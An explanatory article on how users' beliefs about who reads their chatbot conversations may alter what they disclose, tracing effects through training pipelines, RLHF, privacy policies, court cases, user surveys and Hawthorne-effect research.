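# How being observed changes what people tell AI systems, and what that does to training data

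## How conversations become training data, and where observation enters

People who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini leave a record of what they asked, what the system answered and sometimes what they thought of the answer. Developers train later models on some of these records and analyse others to learn what people use the systems for. Both uses work best when the records accurately reflect what people want to know and what they like. But someone who thinks a stranger will read the conversation, or that a model will learn from it, may ask a different question or give a different rating. This is an observation effect, a change in behaviour caused by a person's belief that someone or something records, reads or will use what they do. An older term, the Hawthorne effect, goes back to factory studies of the 1920s and 1930s and refers to people behaving differently because they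 know researchers are studying them.

The definition of observation depends on what the user believes. Someone who wrongly thinks that a human reads every message may hold back, while human reviewers, however many there are, will not have that effect on a user who has never heard of them.

Between the belief and a trained model lies a long chain. The user's words or clicks have to change, the changed record has to reach a dataset, and training has to pass the change on. Nobody appears to have measured the whole chain in one deployed system, so claims about its far end rest partly on inference. (AI researchers also study models that behave differently when they detect a test. That is a separate problem, since there it is the model that is under observation.)

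### One conversation, from typing to statistics

Suppose a delivery van driver asks a chatbot why his left hand has started to tremble. He adds that he drinks most nights and wonders whether that has something to do with it.

A user's message travels to the developer's servers, where a model writes an answer and the system stores both. The stored record usually includes more than the text. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists device type, interaction logs and the user's general location, among many other things. Whether the developer can use the conversation for training depends on the account type and on settings that vary by company.

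Conversations that can go on to training are filtered next. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it separates chats from the user's ID and uses software to remove or obscure sensitive data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the later steps at Meta in unusual detail. Meta uses people's chats as part of the training data for the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It first removes material that fails its privacy and safety checks. Software then groups the remaining messages by similarity of meaning and removes near-duplicates. Finally, the team adjusts the mix. At least a tenth of the sample must come from the opening turn of a conversation, and no single character may supply more than 3%. The team also monitors language, region and conversation length.

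Those characters exist for entertainment and company, and a general assistant may well have different quotas. Still, the driver's question could drop out of a dataset for similar reasons. It might name his clinic, thousands of people might have asked nearly the same thing, or the sample might already hold enough long conversations in English. These reasons are unrelated to observation, so a dataset would be a selection of conversations even if nobody feared being read.

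A person may also read the conversation. Google passes a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, who judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. OpenAI says its staff or contractors may look at content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. To judge an answer, a reviewer working on model quality also has to read the question, including what the user said about drinking.

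AI companies can compile usage statistics separately, without anyone needing to read the raw text. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for doing this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, software groups similar summaries, a model gives each group a title, and the tool discards groups that come from too few accounts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method, in which software strips personal details from messages and automated classifiers then sort them.

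The wording of a question can change how it is classified. In the OpenAI scheme, "Practical Guidance" covers advice tailored to the user, and "Seeking Information" covers facts that would be the same for everyone. The driver's question as he typed it probably belongs under Practical Guidance. If he had asked only what makes hands tremble, it would probably count as Seeking Information, and the statistics would show one fewer person asking a chatbot about his own problems.

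### RLHF in three stages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people will probably prefer. It starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word by training on an enormous amount of text. This model tends to continue a question with more text of the same kind instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which OpenAI established in 2022.

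The developer first fine-tunes the model on many questions paired with good answers, until it reliably responds to a question with an answer. People write some of these answers, and existing models generate others.

The developer next trains a second model, called the reward model, to score answers. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer, and these records are the preference data used for training. A fairly simple formula relates the scores to the choices, so that answers people picked score higher than those they passed over. People may prefer an incorrect answer if it looks better than the alternative. Once trained, the reward model can score answers in place of the raters, including answers no human has seen.

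In the last stage, the developer optimises the main model against the reward model. The main model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Lambert describes the reward signal as a proxy at best, and developers have to limit how far they optimise the model for the score.

The training process has access only to the choices raters recorded, not to what they privately thought. If raters chose differently because they felt watched, the reward model fits those choices.

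The driver's conversation can enter training in two ways. He may rate the answer, and the rating may become feedback. His question can also become a training prompt, even if nobody rates the conversation. In Meta's pipeline, a model writes several new answers to a real user's message, a reward model picks the best, and that answer becomes a training example if its score is high enough. If users who ask about tremors leave out their drinking, the next model will be trained on questions that don't mention it.

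Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this affects a current model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also rewards answers software can check, such as those in mathematics or programming. Developers also use AI systems for some of the comparisons that people used to make, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not public.

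### Ratings by users, ratings by paid raters, and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is feedback a person gives deliberately, such as by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down or picking one of two answers shown side by side. These clicks can feed directly into training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that used thumbs data as one of its reward signals. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explain that a thumbs click can also make the entire conversation around it available for training, which the user may not have in mind.

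Paid raters also give explicit feedback. A developer usually hires them through a specialist company, agrees on long written instructions with it, and receives the judgements in batches. The raters may write their own prompts and chat with the model, or they may judge answers in other people's conversations. At Meta they also tag faults, such as a refusal to answer a harmless question, and rewrite weak answers. Nie and colleagues used the preferences of trained annotators as their main reward signal because signals from ordinary users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

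Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from users' behavior. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give clicks, copies and skips as examples. *Mind the Goal* (2025), which is about a workplace chatbot, adds rephrasing the question, giving up, switching to a search engine and taking a long time to reply. Meta has tried using whether a person writes again within ten minutes as a signal. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company behind the coding tool Cursor turned users' reactions to its model's work, such as a dissatisfied follow-up message, into rewards and produced a new version of the model as often as every five hours.

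Using behavior as feedback is attractive because nobody has to stop and rate anything, but behavior is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues point out that a person may be happy with an answer and not copy it, and that people copy some kinds of answer far more often than others. Observation adds another possible explanation for what people do. If the driver closes the app straight after the answer, the log looks the same whether he was satisfied, was frightened, or remembered that his employer pays for the account.

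### Four kinds of observer

People who feel watched do not all have the same watcher in mind, and it matters which one they mean.

The least personal kind of observation is automated logging, in which software stores the conversation and perhaps runs a safety check on it. Many people may not mind this, but those who realize that every other kind of observer depends on the stored copy may mind it a good deal.

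The driver may be embarrassed to have a human reviewer read his conversation, even though the two will probably never meet and the reviewer may have no idea who he is.

What a user types or clicks may change how a later model behaves, even though the training process doesn't judge him. He could worry that his details will appear in someone else's answer. He could also see a chance to influence the system, a motive he wouldn't have if his conversation were only reviewed or logged.

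A court, an employer or the police could also use a chat against a man who drives for a living and has just typed that he drinks most nights. In February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over notes for his legal defence that he had drafted with Claude, as Arshad reports in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence in US Court* (2026) links such cases to the lack of legal privilege, which normally protects what a client tells a lawyer. Both the police and the other side in a civil suit can seek chats, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). Google tells its business customers that administrators of the workplace version of Gemini decide whether to save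 staff conversations and for how long.

### Four ways the data can change

He might alter what he says, so that "most nights" becomes "a glass at weekends" or the trembling hand becomes a friend's. People tend to give answers that others will approve of instead of accurate ones, which psychologists and survey researchers call social desirability bias. This kind of change is hard to find afterwards because the conversation looks complete and nothing in it marks the false part.

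A man who thinks he is being observed might ask an AI system about his tremor without mentioning his drinking, or he might not ask at all. This is called a chilling effect when he gives up lawful speech or enquiry because he fears surveillance, exposure or legal trouble. If he omits the drinking, the rest of the conversation is still in the data, but a question he never asks leaves no record, and a developer who counts health questions will count one fewer.

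The driver might also try to teach the system. Perhaps the answer suited him, but he thinks a chatbot should send people with a tremor to a doctor sooner, so he clicks thumbs-down in the hope that the next version will. This is strategic feedback, meaning behaviour or ratings that a person chooses to influence what a system learns rather than to report what they think. It need not be hostile. The driver means well, but his click is still a misleading record of how useful he found the answer.

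Finally, he might say exactly what he would have said anyway but keep the record out of the dataset by opting out of training, using a temporary chat or deleting the conversation. The remaining data are then honest but incomplete. If the missing people or topics differ systematically from those that remain, the result is selection bias. This bias can also arise earlier, when people decide whether to take part at all. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, came from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, so it excludes anyone unwilling to accept those terms.

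The same person may do several of these things in one evening, and some of them may not make the data worse. For example, a user who believes a careful reviewer will improve the answers might describe his symptoms more fully.

### Paid raters are observed too

Paid raters are observed too, so their ratings shouldn't be treated as an unobserved standard for checking everyone else's. They know their judgements will train a model, they follow instructions, and somebody checks their work. Lambert describes early weeks of calibration in a typical contract, after which the developer expects to discard a good share of the first batches for poor quality. For one image-related task at Meta, several people reviewed each item, and the team kept only items on which the reviewers largely agreed.

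A rater in that position has some reason to pick the answer that the guidelines or the other raters would favour. Often the developer wants this, and a rater who expects a check may also read more carefully. But the choice then reflects the rater's reading of the guidelines as much as their own preference, and Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Paid raters mostly avoid the driver's difficulty, because when they judge an answer about a trembling hand, the hand is usually someone else's.

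## What users are told and believe about who can read their chats

Employers tell paid raters that someone checks their work. Ordinary users have to work out who might read their chats from settings menus, privacy policies and the news. Surveys suggest that they reach very different conclusions, and any effect of observation on what they type depends on what they believe.

### What the companies tell users

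Two studies compare what the large developers say. King, Klyman and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policies, FAQs and similar documents from six US companies, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, reviewed the policies, help pages and screens of five services in February 2026. Both studies cover what the companies reserve the right to do, not how often they do it, and outsiders can't say how likely it is that a person will read any given chat.

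Training on consumer chats is now the usual default. King and colleagues concluded that all six companies do it, although for Amazon they relied on a notice inside its chatbot because its written policies don't mention AI training. Anthropic was the last of the six to switch, in September 2025. Business customers' chats are usually excluded by default, so the same person may supply training data from his own phone but not from his work laptop.

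Most services let consumers switch training off, but what they give up by doing so varies. Christakis recorded these arrangements as of 23 February 2026:

| Service | Training on consumer chats | What happens if the user switches it off | Storage periods the company states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default | Chat history stays | About 30 days for temporary chats |
| Gemini (Google) | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | New chats no longer appear in the saved history | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
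| Claude (Anthropic) | On by default | No stated loss of features; back-end storage falls from up to 5 years to 30 days | Up to 2 years for chats that safety software has flagged |
| Grok (xAI) | On by default | Grok still works | About 30 days for private chats |
| DeepSeek | The policy allows it; the default is unclear | An opt-out exists, but the steps are unclear | No clear period for reviewed chats |

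Someone who wants to return to a Gemini conversation about his health a week later has to leave on the setting that also lets Google use the conversation. Leaving it on is therefore weak evidence of whether he minds people reading his chats.

At OpenAI and xAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response makes the whole conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. Suppose the van driver has opted out, tells ChatGPT about his drinking, and ten messages later gives a thumbs-up to a stretching exercise. His messages about drinking may then be used for training too. According to Christakis, xAI explains this on a help page but not beside the opt-out switch. Christakis argues that a feedback click shouldn't silently override a choice the user made for the whole account.

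Opting out has other limits that users could easily miss. It generally applies only to future training and can't remove what a model has already learned. Anthropic also says it may use conversations flagged by its safety software to improve its safety models, even if the user has opted out.

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all offer a temporary or private mode, which keeps a chat out of the visible history and out of training. The company still holds a copy for a while, and can keep it longer for legal or safety reasons. A temporary chat therefore protects users reasonably well against a future model repeating what they wrote, but less well against a reviewer or a court reading it.

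All five companies in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have people read conversations. Google is the most direct, asking Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The others mostly explain human review in help pages and policies, which users are less likely to have open while typing. If a Google reviewer has seen a chat, deleting the chat doesn't delete the reviewed copy, because Google stores that copy separately.

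Google and Anthropic say they detach chats from the user's account before review. That helps, but people identify themselves in what they write. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user.

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for logged-in US adults on its free tier and its Go subscription. It personalises the advertisements by default and, if the user has the memory feature on, uses past chats to choose them. The other four companies presented their services as free of advertising at the time, and all five promise in some form not to sell user data.

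All this is public, but a user would have to go looking for it. King and colleagues needed six documents to establish OpenAI's practices alone. Christakis asked each of the five chatbots, as an ordinary user might, how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas typed into a chat would leak to other users. All five began by calling the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out, using private modes and replacing the name of a new concept with a placeholder. A chatbot's account of its own company's practices isn't reliable evidence about those practices, and this was a single question on a single day. But the answers do suggest that two people could ask the same chatbot and form different beliefs about the risk, depending on whether they read past the first sentence.

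### How chats end up in court

In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as potential evidence in a copyright case led by the New York Times. The order affected more than 400 million users and included conversations they had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep preserving everything ended that September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million randomly chosen conversations with names and other identifying details removed.

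The plaintiffs wanted evidence about copyright, so the driver's tremor would not have helped them. But for several months, users who expected a deleted ordinary ChatGPT conversation to be gone within 30 days were wrong, even if they had read the policy carefully.

In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors wanted to read the chats in which Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, had prepared defence notes with Claude. Heppner argued that they were confidential, but Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against him in February 2026. According to *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the judge found that they were covered by neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Attorney-client privilege requires a conversation with a lawyer, and Claude has no law licence.

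NAAG (2026), the association of US state attorneys general, describes two more parts of the reasoning. First, the terms covering Heppner's chats allowed disclosure in response to valid legal demands or in a dispute. Second, he had used Claude on his own initiative. Privilege can extend to an outside expert who helps a lawyer give advice, but Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to consult anyone. The terms therefore counted against Heppner even though few users read such terms and he may never have thought about them.

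*Heppner* is one trial judge's decision and doesn't bind other courts. Users may learn of it mainly through their lawyers. beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026), which reproduces an April Reuters report, describes attorneys telling clients that prosecutors or opponents in a lawsuit could demand their chats. People who already have a lawyer will presumably hear this sooner than people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer.

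In August 2026, The Washington Post reviewed public records and local news stories for *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) and found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, since police and civil litigants don't have to present in court everything they obtain, according to the passages quoted by Slashdot.

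In one case, a teenager identified in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction and harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father had meant by a remark about a settlement. In TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), a partner at the firm representing him says the messages made no difference to the outcome. The partner also says that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist, without realising that they could appear in an expert's report for the other side.

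Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a companion article from the Post, reports that in many of the court cases that used chatbot transcripts, police or an opposing party found them on the user's own device. Opting out of training does not prevent this. In a few cases, the AI company had reported the user. In one, a Florida man pleaded guilty to stalking and threat charges after OpenAI contacted the FBI about his descriptions of harming an ex-girlfriend.

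OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government and police requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. King and colleagues report that ChatGPT had about 700 million users in August 2025, so this is roughly one user in nine million. The risk to an ordinary person from these requests is tiny, but many more people will read about the boy and his father than will work out that fraction.

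### What users believe

Christakis notes that no large, nationally representative survey has measured what chatbot users think happens to a conversation after they press send. Three smaller surveys come closest, and all predate the *Heppner* ruling.

The most useful for this purpose is Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, published in 2025. They surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month, and they kept privacy out of the recruitment material so as not to attract people who already worried about it. Participants read short scenarios and said whether they had heard of or considered each one before, whether they thought it possible, and how much it concerned them. Four of the scenarios correspond closely to things a user might fear:

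| Scenario | Had considered it before | Thought it possible | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 75.8% | 99.1% | 9.0% |
| The company's staff read a user's chats | 39.8% | 91.0% | 25.2% |
| The authorities use chats as evidence in a criminal investigation | 46.4% | 93.4% | 29.4% |
| Advertisers use insights from chats about a health problem | 39.3% | 91.9% | 51.7% |

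Almost everyone agreed that staff could read chats once a researcher raised the idea, but only four in ten had thought of it before. The lower figure is the better guide to behaviour because nobody raises the idea while a user is typing. Even that figure may be too high, since people who have thought of it before may not have it in mind during a chat.

More people knew about training than about any other kind of observation, and fewer minded it. Malki and colleagues suspect that many participants understood it loosely, as a company using data to improve an app, without considering that a model might memorise what they wrote. Opinion on criminal investigations was more divided. A third of participants were not concerned at all, and about one in seven were very concerned.

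The advertising scenario, in which someone sells the insights to outside advertisers, went further than anything OpenAI has announced. A user who confuses the scenario with OpenAI's announced plans may share less for fear of a sale that the company has promised not to make.

Participants knew less about their controls. Only 28.9% knew they could opt out of training, and 7.1% had done so. Over a third (36.0%) thought opting out would also remove what the model had already learned from them, and another 10% thought the company would keep training on their data anyway. The most common protective step was deleting chat history, which 31.3% had done. Most participants (76.4%) expected deletion to be permanent and immediate, although OpenAI's standard period for removing deleted chats is 30 days.

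Mistaken beliefs about privacy can make users more open or more guarded. Someone who thinks deletion erases everything immediately may write more freely than they would if they knew about the delay. Someone who assumes the company ignores opt-outs may stay guarded after opting out, even if the company honours the request.

For the second survey, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) questioned 300 US adults who used ChatGPT and reported the results in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Most respondents (82%) rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, but on average they leaned towards doubting that their own chats would stay private. They rated their agreement with that statement at an average of 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The standard deviation was 27.6 points, so many must have been fairly confident of privacy and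 others must have had almost no confidence.

Nearly half (47%) nonetheless said they discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% discussed their finances. The worry may still have affected what they disclosed, because the survey recorded only topics, and a person can discuss his health while leaving out embarrassing details.

Tran and colleagues also ran an experiment on who receives the data. Each participant judged how appropriate it was to share chats in 30 short scenarios, in which the researchers randomly varied the recipient, the purpose, the kind of conversation and several safeguards. Ratings did not detectably differ between a hospital, a government agency and a big technology company, or between research and advertising. They did depend on whether the user had been told and whether somebody had removed names and personal details, but these effects were small. On a 100-point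 scale, sharing chats without informing the user scored about four points lower than asking first.

This differs from the UK survey, where concern about advertising far exceeded concern about training. The studies' designs may explain much of the gap. Malki and colleagues gave participants a separate story for each use, and the advertising story involved a sick person. Tran and colleagues changed a phrase or two in a paragraph that participants had already read many times in other versions, and every version involved sharing chats that the participant might not have wanted shared at all. Their result is good evidence that people dislike such sharing in general, but weaker evidence that a user would write the same message whether it would be shared with a hospital or the police.

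The third survey, *From Awareness to Practice*, presented by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen in February 2026, covered 267 US chatbot users recruited through social media and personal contacts. They were younger and better educated than the US population. On average, they did not feel well informed about how chatbots handle data (2.30 on a five-point scale) or confident that chatbots handle it securely and responsibly (1.98). About 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, but the 7% opt-out rate in the UK survey suggests that fewer people actually do so.

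### Why awareness is uneven across a dataset

The surveys suggest that most users have some idea that companies train on chats, fewer than half have thought about a person or a court reading them, and few understand the controls. In the UK survey, participants over 45 were among the least likely to have considered that the authorities could use chats as evidence; in one of the older age groups, the odds were about a quarter of those for people aged 25 to 34. The odds of having considered training were about a fifth as high for participants whose education ended at high school as for those with a bachelor's degree. People who used more than one chatbot were more aware of training and more likely to have opted out. Only 15 participants had opted out, so the exact size of the opt-out differences means little.

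In the survey by Gumusel and colleagues, people who used chatbots several times a day felt better informed, saw greater privacy risks and were more likely to say they would adjust their settings. Heavy users also have more conversations per person, so if this pattern holds more widely, wary users account for a larger share of conversations than of users. A survey that counts each person once would therefore understate the share of conversations that come from wary users.

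A made-up example shows how uneven awareness could distort usage statistics. Suppose that in each of two age groups, 10% of people asking about their health would mention drinking if they felt unobserved. Suppose also that 60% of the younger group and 20% of the older group know that staff may read chats, and that half of those who know leave the drinking out. The logs will then show drinking in 7% of the younger group's health questions and 9% of the older group's. An analyst would mistake the difference in awareness for a difference in drinking, and collecting more conversations wouldn't correct the error.

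Knowing who can read their chats may or may not change what people type to a similar degree. But if it has any effect, a developer can't correct the data by assuming that everyone held back by the same amount.

Awareness also shifts over time. In *Understanding Users’ Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) collected about 2.5 million posts from December 2022 to July 2024 on Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum. Only 1.2% concerned security or privacy, and the users who wrote them ranged from people who guarded their data carefully to people who had given up trying. The topics changed with the news. Posts about sharing data with third parties increased after Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and posts about privacy law increased after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT.

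People who post on a ChatGPT forum follow such news more closely than most, so the wider public may react later or less. Still, conversations from before and after a widely reported event may come from users with different ideas about who is reading. If a developer saw fewer legal questions in the spring of 2026, it could be because fewer people had legal problems, or because more people had heard about Bradley Heppner and chose not to ask.

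## How people present themselves when they are watched

Someone who has heard about Bradley Heppner's case may still type what they would have typed otherwise. Researchers have long asked whether people behave differently when they think somebody is watching. They have mostly studied this in factories, clinics and surveys, and more recently in experiments on people working with AI. Applying this evidence to chatbots takes some inference.

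### What happened at Hawthorne

In 1924 the US National Research Council tested whether better lighting made workers more productive at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago. In the usual telling, output rose every time the engineers changed the lights, even when they dimmed them, because the workers were responding to the attention. The computer scientist Koustuv Saha retells this story in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (2025) and applies it to chatbots.

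For decades nobody could check the evidence for the Hawthorne effect, because experts thought the data no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009) found the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and analysed them in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*

The workers were women in three departments who assembled telephone switches and wound coils of wire. From November 1924 the engineers varied the artificial light in all three rooms, and from February 1926 in only one. The brightest light was nine times the original level. In the last phase they blacked out the windows and lowered the light step by step, keeping it at the dimmest level for only one day.

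The workers were probably just less productive in summer. In the first year, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, then fell when the experiments stopped for the summer, which fits the legend. But when the engineers resumed the experiments in only one room, output rose in the other two as well, and the next summer it fell in all three.

The idea that every change in lighting raised output has a mundane explanation. The engineers altered the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so each new level began on a Monday. Output was very low on Saturdays and jumped on Mondays by just as much whether or not the lights had changed. Levitt and List call the famous data patterns "entirely fictional".

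They did find weaker hints. Output was 3–4% higher while experiments were going on, but this difference disappeared once they compared days within the same room and month. Workers also responded more to changes in lamplight than in daylight, which fits the idea that the experimenters' involvement mattered, but a typical change in the lamps moved output by less than 1%.

Another series of experiments at the plant, from 1928 to 1932, added to the legend. Management and staff changed during those years, and workers feared losing their jobs in the Depression, so it is hard to attribute changes in output to observation. Levitt and List examined daily records from part of this series and again found little support for the effect.

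### Better evidence, and less of a single effect

In *The Hawthorne Effect*, McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007) randomly varied how much attention participants received in a trial of the herbal remedy ginkgo biloba. They recruited 176 people with mild to moderate dementia in and around London. Half had full assessment visits at the start and after two, four and six months. The other half had a short assessment at the start and a full one at six months, and got their pills by post in between.

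At six months, the people with more visits scored two points better on a 70-point test of cognition, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.9 points. Trials of dementia drugs have found a benefit of about that size. But the people with more visits rated their own quality of life 1.4 points lower, on a scale from 13 to 52, while their carers' ratings showed no difference.

McCarney and colleagues doubt that the visits improved anyone's cognition. Practice at the test may have improved patients' scores, although the researchers changed the word lists each time. They suggest that the lower quality-of-life ratings may have been more honest, because these patients had got to know the people asking. Or the extra visits may have reminded patients of their illness. If the ratings were more honest, being observed by someone familiar can make people more candid.

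The trial has limits as evidence about observation. Patients and researchers knew who was getting more visits, and 26 people in the intensive group missed part of the schedule, compared with 12 in the other group. Everyone also knew they were in a study, so the trial compared more attention with less and had no unobserved group.

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, gathered 19 studies designed to test whether being observed or questioned by researchers changes people's behaviour. Twelve found some statistically significant evidence that it does. Pooling the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17: if half of people would do something anyway, about 54% would do it when researchers observed or questioned them. The five randomised trials in that pool gave an odds ratio of only 1.06, with a confidence interval that included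 1, which means no effect.

The effect of being watched varies widely around the average. In one of the studies, ten paediatricians prescribed unnecessary antibiotics in 46% of viral cases when unobserved, but in 17% when researchers taped the consultation. They thought the study was about communication, so they were not simply giving the researchers what they had asked for. Hospital staff used antiseptic hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when a nurse watched them covertly, and on 45% during an announced study. But academics who knew that researchers were studying their peer reviews wrote reviews of the same quality as those who didn't know.

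McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect, and that researchers should stop using the term without qualification. Studies under that label examine filling in a questionnaire, being watched at work and knowing about a trial, which may affect people for different reasons. Researchers also apply the label after the fact, when results disappoint them. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, give an example from their own work. They had tested whether waiting-room posters and pamphlets increased flu vaccination, and uptake rose in both arms of the trial while public health data showed a decrease. They wondered whether this was a Hawthorne effect, then found that the literature had no clear definition of one.

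McCambridge and colleagues propose "research participation effects" as a starting point for developing better concepts. Their review implies that developers have no standard figure, such as 17%, to use for how much observation changes what people type.

Testing for such effects is complicated because participants may work out what the researcher expects and adjust their behaviour to suit, which is called an experimenter demand effect. If a researcher tells half the participants that someone will watch them, those participants may guess what the study is about and play along. The result would then partly reflect cooperation with the researcher, which has no obvious counterpart when the van driver asks a chatbot about his hand. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) points out that what the researcher seems to want may also differ from what is socially acceptable.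 Someone might exaggerate an embarrassing habit because the study appears to be looking for it.

### Which answers change, and by how much

Unlike most people who study the effects of being observed, survey researchers can sometimes check an answer against a record. They can compare what people say about voting with the electoral roll, or what they say about drug use with a clinical test.

*Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review by Tourangeau and Yan (2007), found that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and largely depends on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties. How much they edit depends on whether they have anything embarrassing to report and on how the questions are asked. The same person may therefore answer honestly in one setting and not in another, so people's beliefs about who reads a chat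 could affect what they tell an AI system.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain social desirability bias as a trade-off between the consequences of breaking a social norm and the discomfort of misreporting. Those consequences may include material ones, such as legal trouble, and other people's disapproval. Self-image also matters, since people may not want to admit something even to themselves. A promise of privacy does not remove that last motive. A driver might tell a chatbot that he drinks less than he does even if he were certain nobody would ever read it.

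Bursztyn and colleagues separate this bias from ordinary mistakes by looking at who gets the answer wrong. People who have done something disreputable often deny it, while very few people falsely confess. Carelessness or forgetting should produce errors in both directions. When the behaviour is one that others admire, such as voting or getting vaccinated, the false answers are mostly from people who claim to have done it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) give figures for voting and quote Tourangeau and Yan's range for drug use.

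| Topic | Direction | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in US elections | Over-reported | 10 to 15 percentage points | Blair and colleagues |
| Drug use | Under-reported | 30–70% of clinically confirmed users under-report it | Tourangeau and Yan |
| Business tax evasion in Uganda | Under-reported | 85% of evaders deny it | Bursztyn and colleagues |
| Social security fraud | Under-reported | Self-reports come to less than half the true figure | Bursztyn and colleagues |
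| Education | Failed classes under-reported, degrees over-reported | Small | Bursztyn and colleagues |

These figures come from people answering direct questions, often for a stranger's benefit. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has a reason to be accurate that a survey respondent lacks, because a false account may get him the wrong advice. The effects are therefore probably different in size when people talk to chatbots, though they may run in the same direction.

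### Telling a computer or telling a person

Chatbots might avoid much of this bias if people felt that they were talking only to a machine. There is fairly good evidence that people admit more when no person hears the answer. In *Design and Results of the Women's Health Study*, Tourangeau, Jobe and colleagues (1997) asked 1,000 women and 100 men sensitive questions and varied five features of the interview. These included whether it took place at home, whether a nurse conducted it, and whether the questions were on paper or on a computer. Having respondents fill in the answers themselves had the most consistent effect. Those who did reported more sexual partners and more sexually transmitted diseases than those who answered an interviewer aloud.

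People interviewed by a computer may still believe that someone is watching. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) separated the effect of this belief from the effect of talking to a computer. The researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist to be interviewed by a "virtual human", an animated woman on a screen who asked about things like sleep and mood, nodded, smiled and offered sympathy. They told some participants that the system was fully automatic, and others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was working it like a puppet. Independently of what participants were told, a person operated the system in some interviews and software ran it in the rest.

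Participants who thought a person was listening reported more fear of being judged during the interview than those who thought it was only a computer, scoring 18.6 against 16.5 on a questionnaire. They also scored higher on a scale measuring how far people present themselves in a good light (59.8 against 56.3). Whether a person was really there had no detectable effect on either score. One participant complained about the listeners: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

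This is the closest the older research comes to a chatbot user's situation, but the differences were modest, and the one in self-presentation only just reached statistical significance. The researchers excluded participants who did not believe what they were told, along with several other groups, leaving 154 in the analysis. Excluding disbelievers makes sense in a study of belief, but it may have left the two groups less alike than random assignment would make them.

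Demand effects are a concern here too. A participant who has just heard that a colleague is watching might guess why the next questionnaire asks about fear of judgement. Gratch and colleagues reply that the self-presentation scale doesn't reveal what it measures. The operators' behaviour is unlikely to explain the result, because they usually didn't know what participants had been told, and the researchers excluded the interviews in which operators found out.

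The paper measured how people felt about disclosing rather than what they disclosed. According to USC, where the team worked, a journal article by Lucas on the research reports that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing them.

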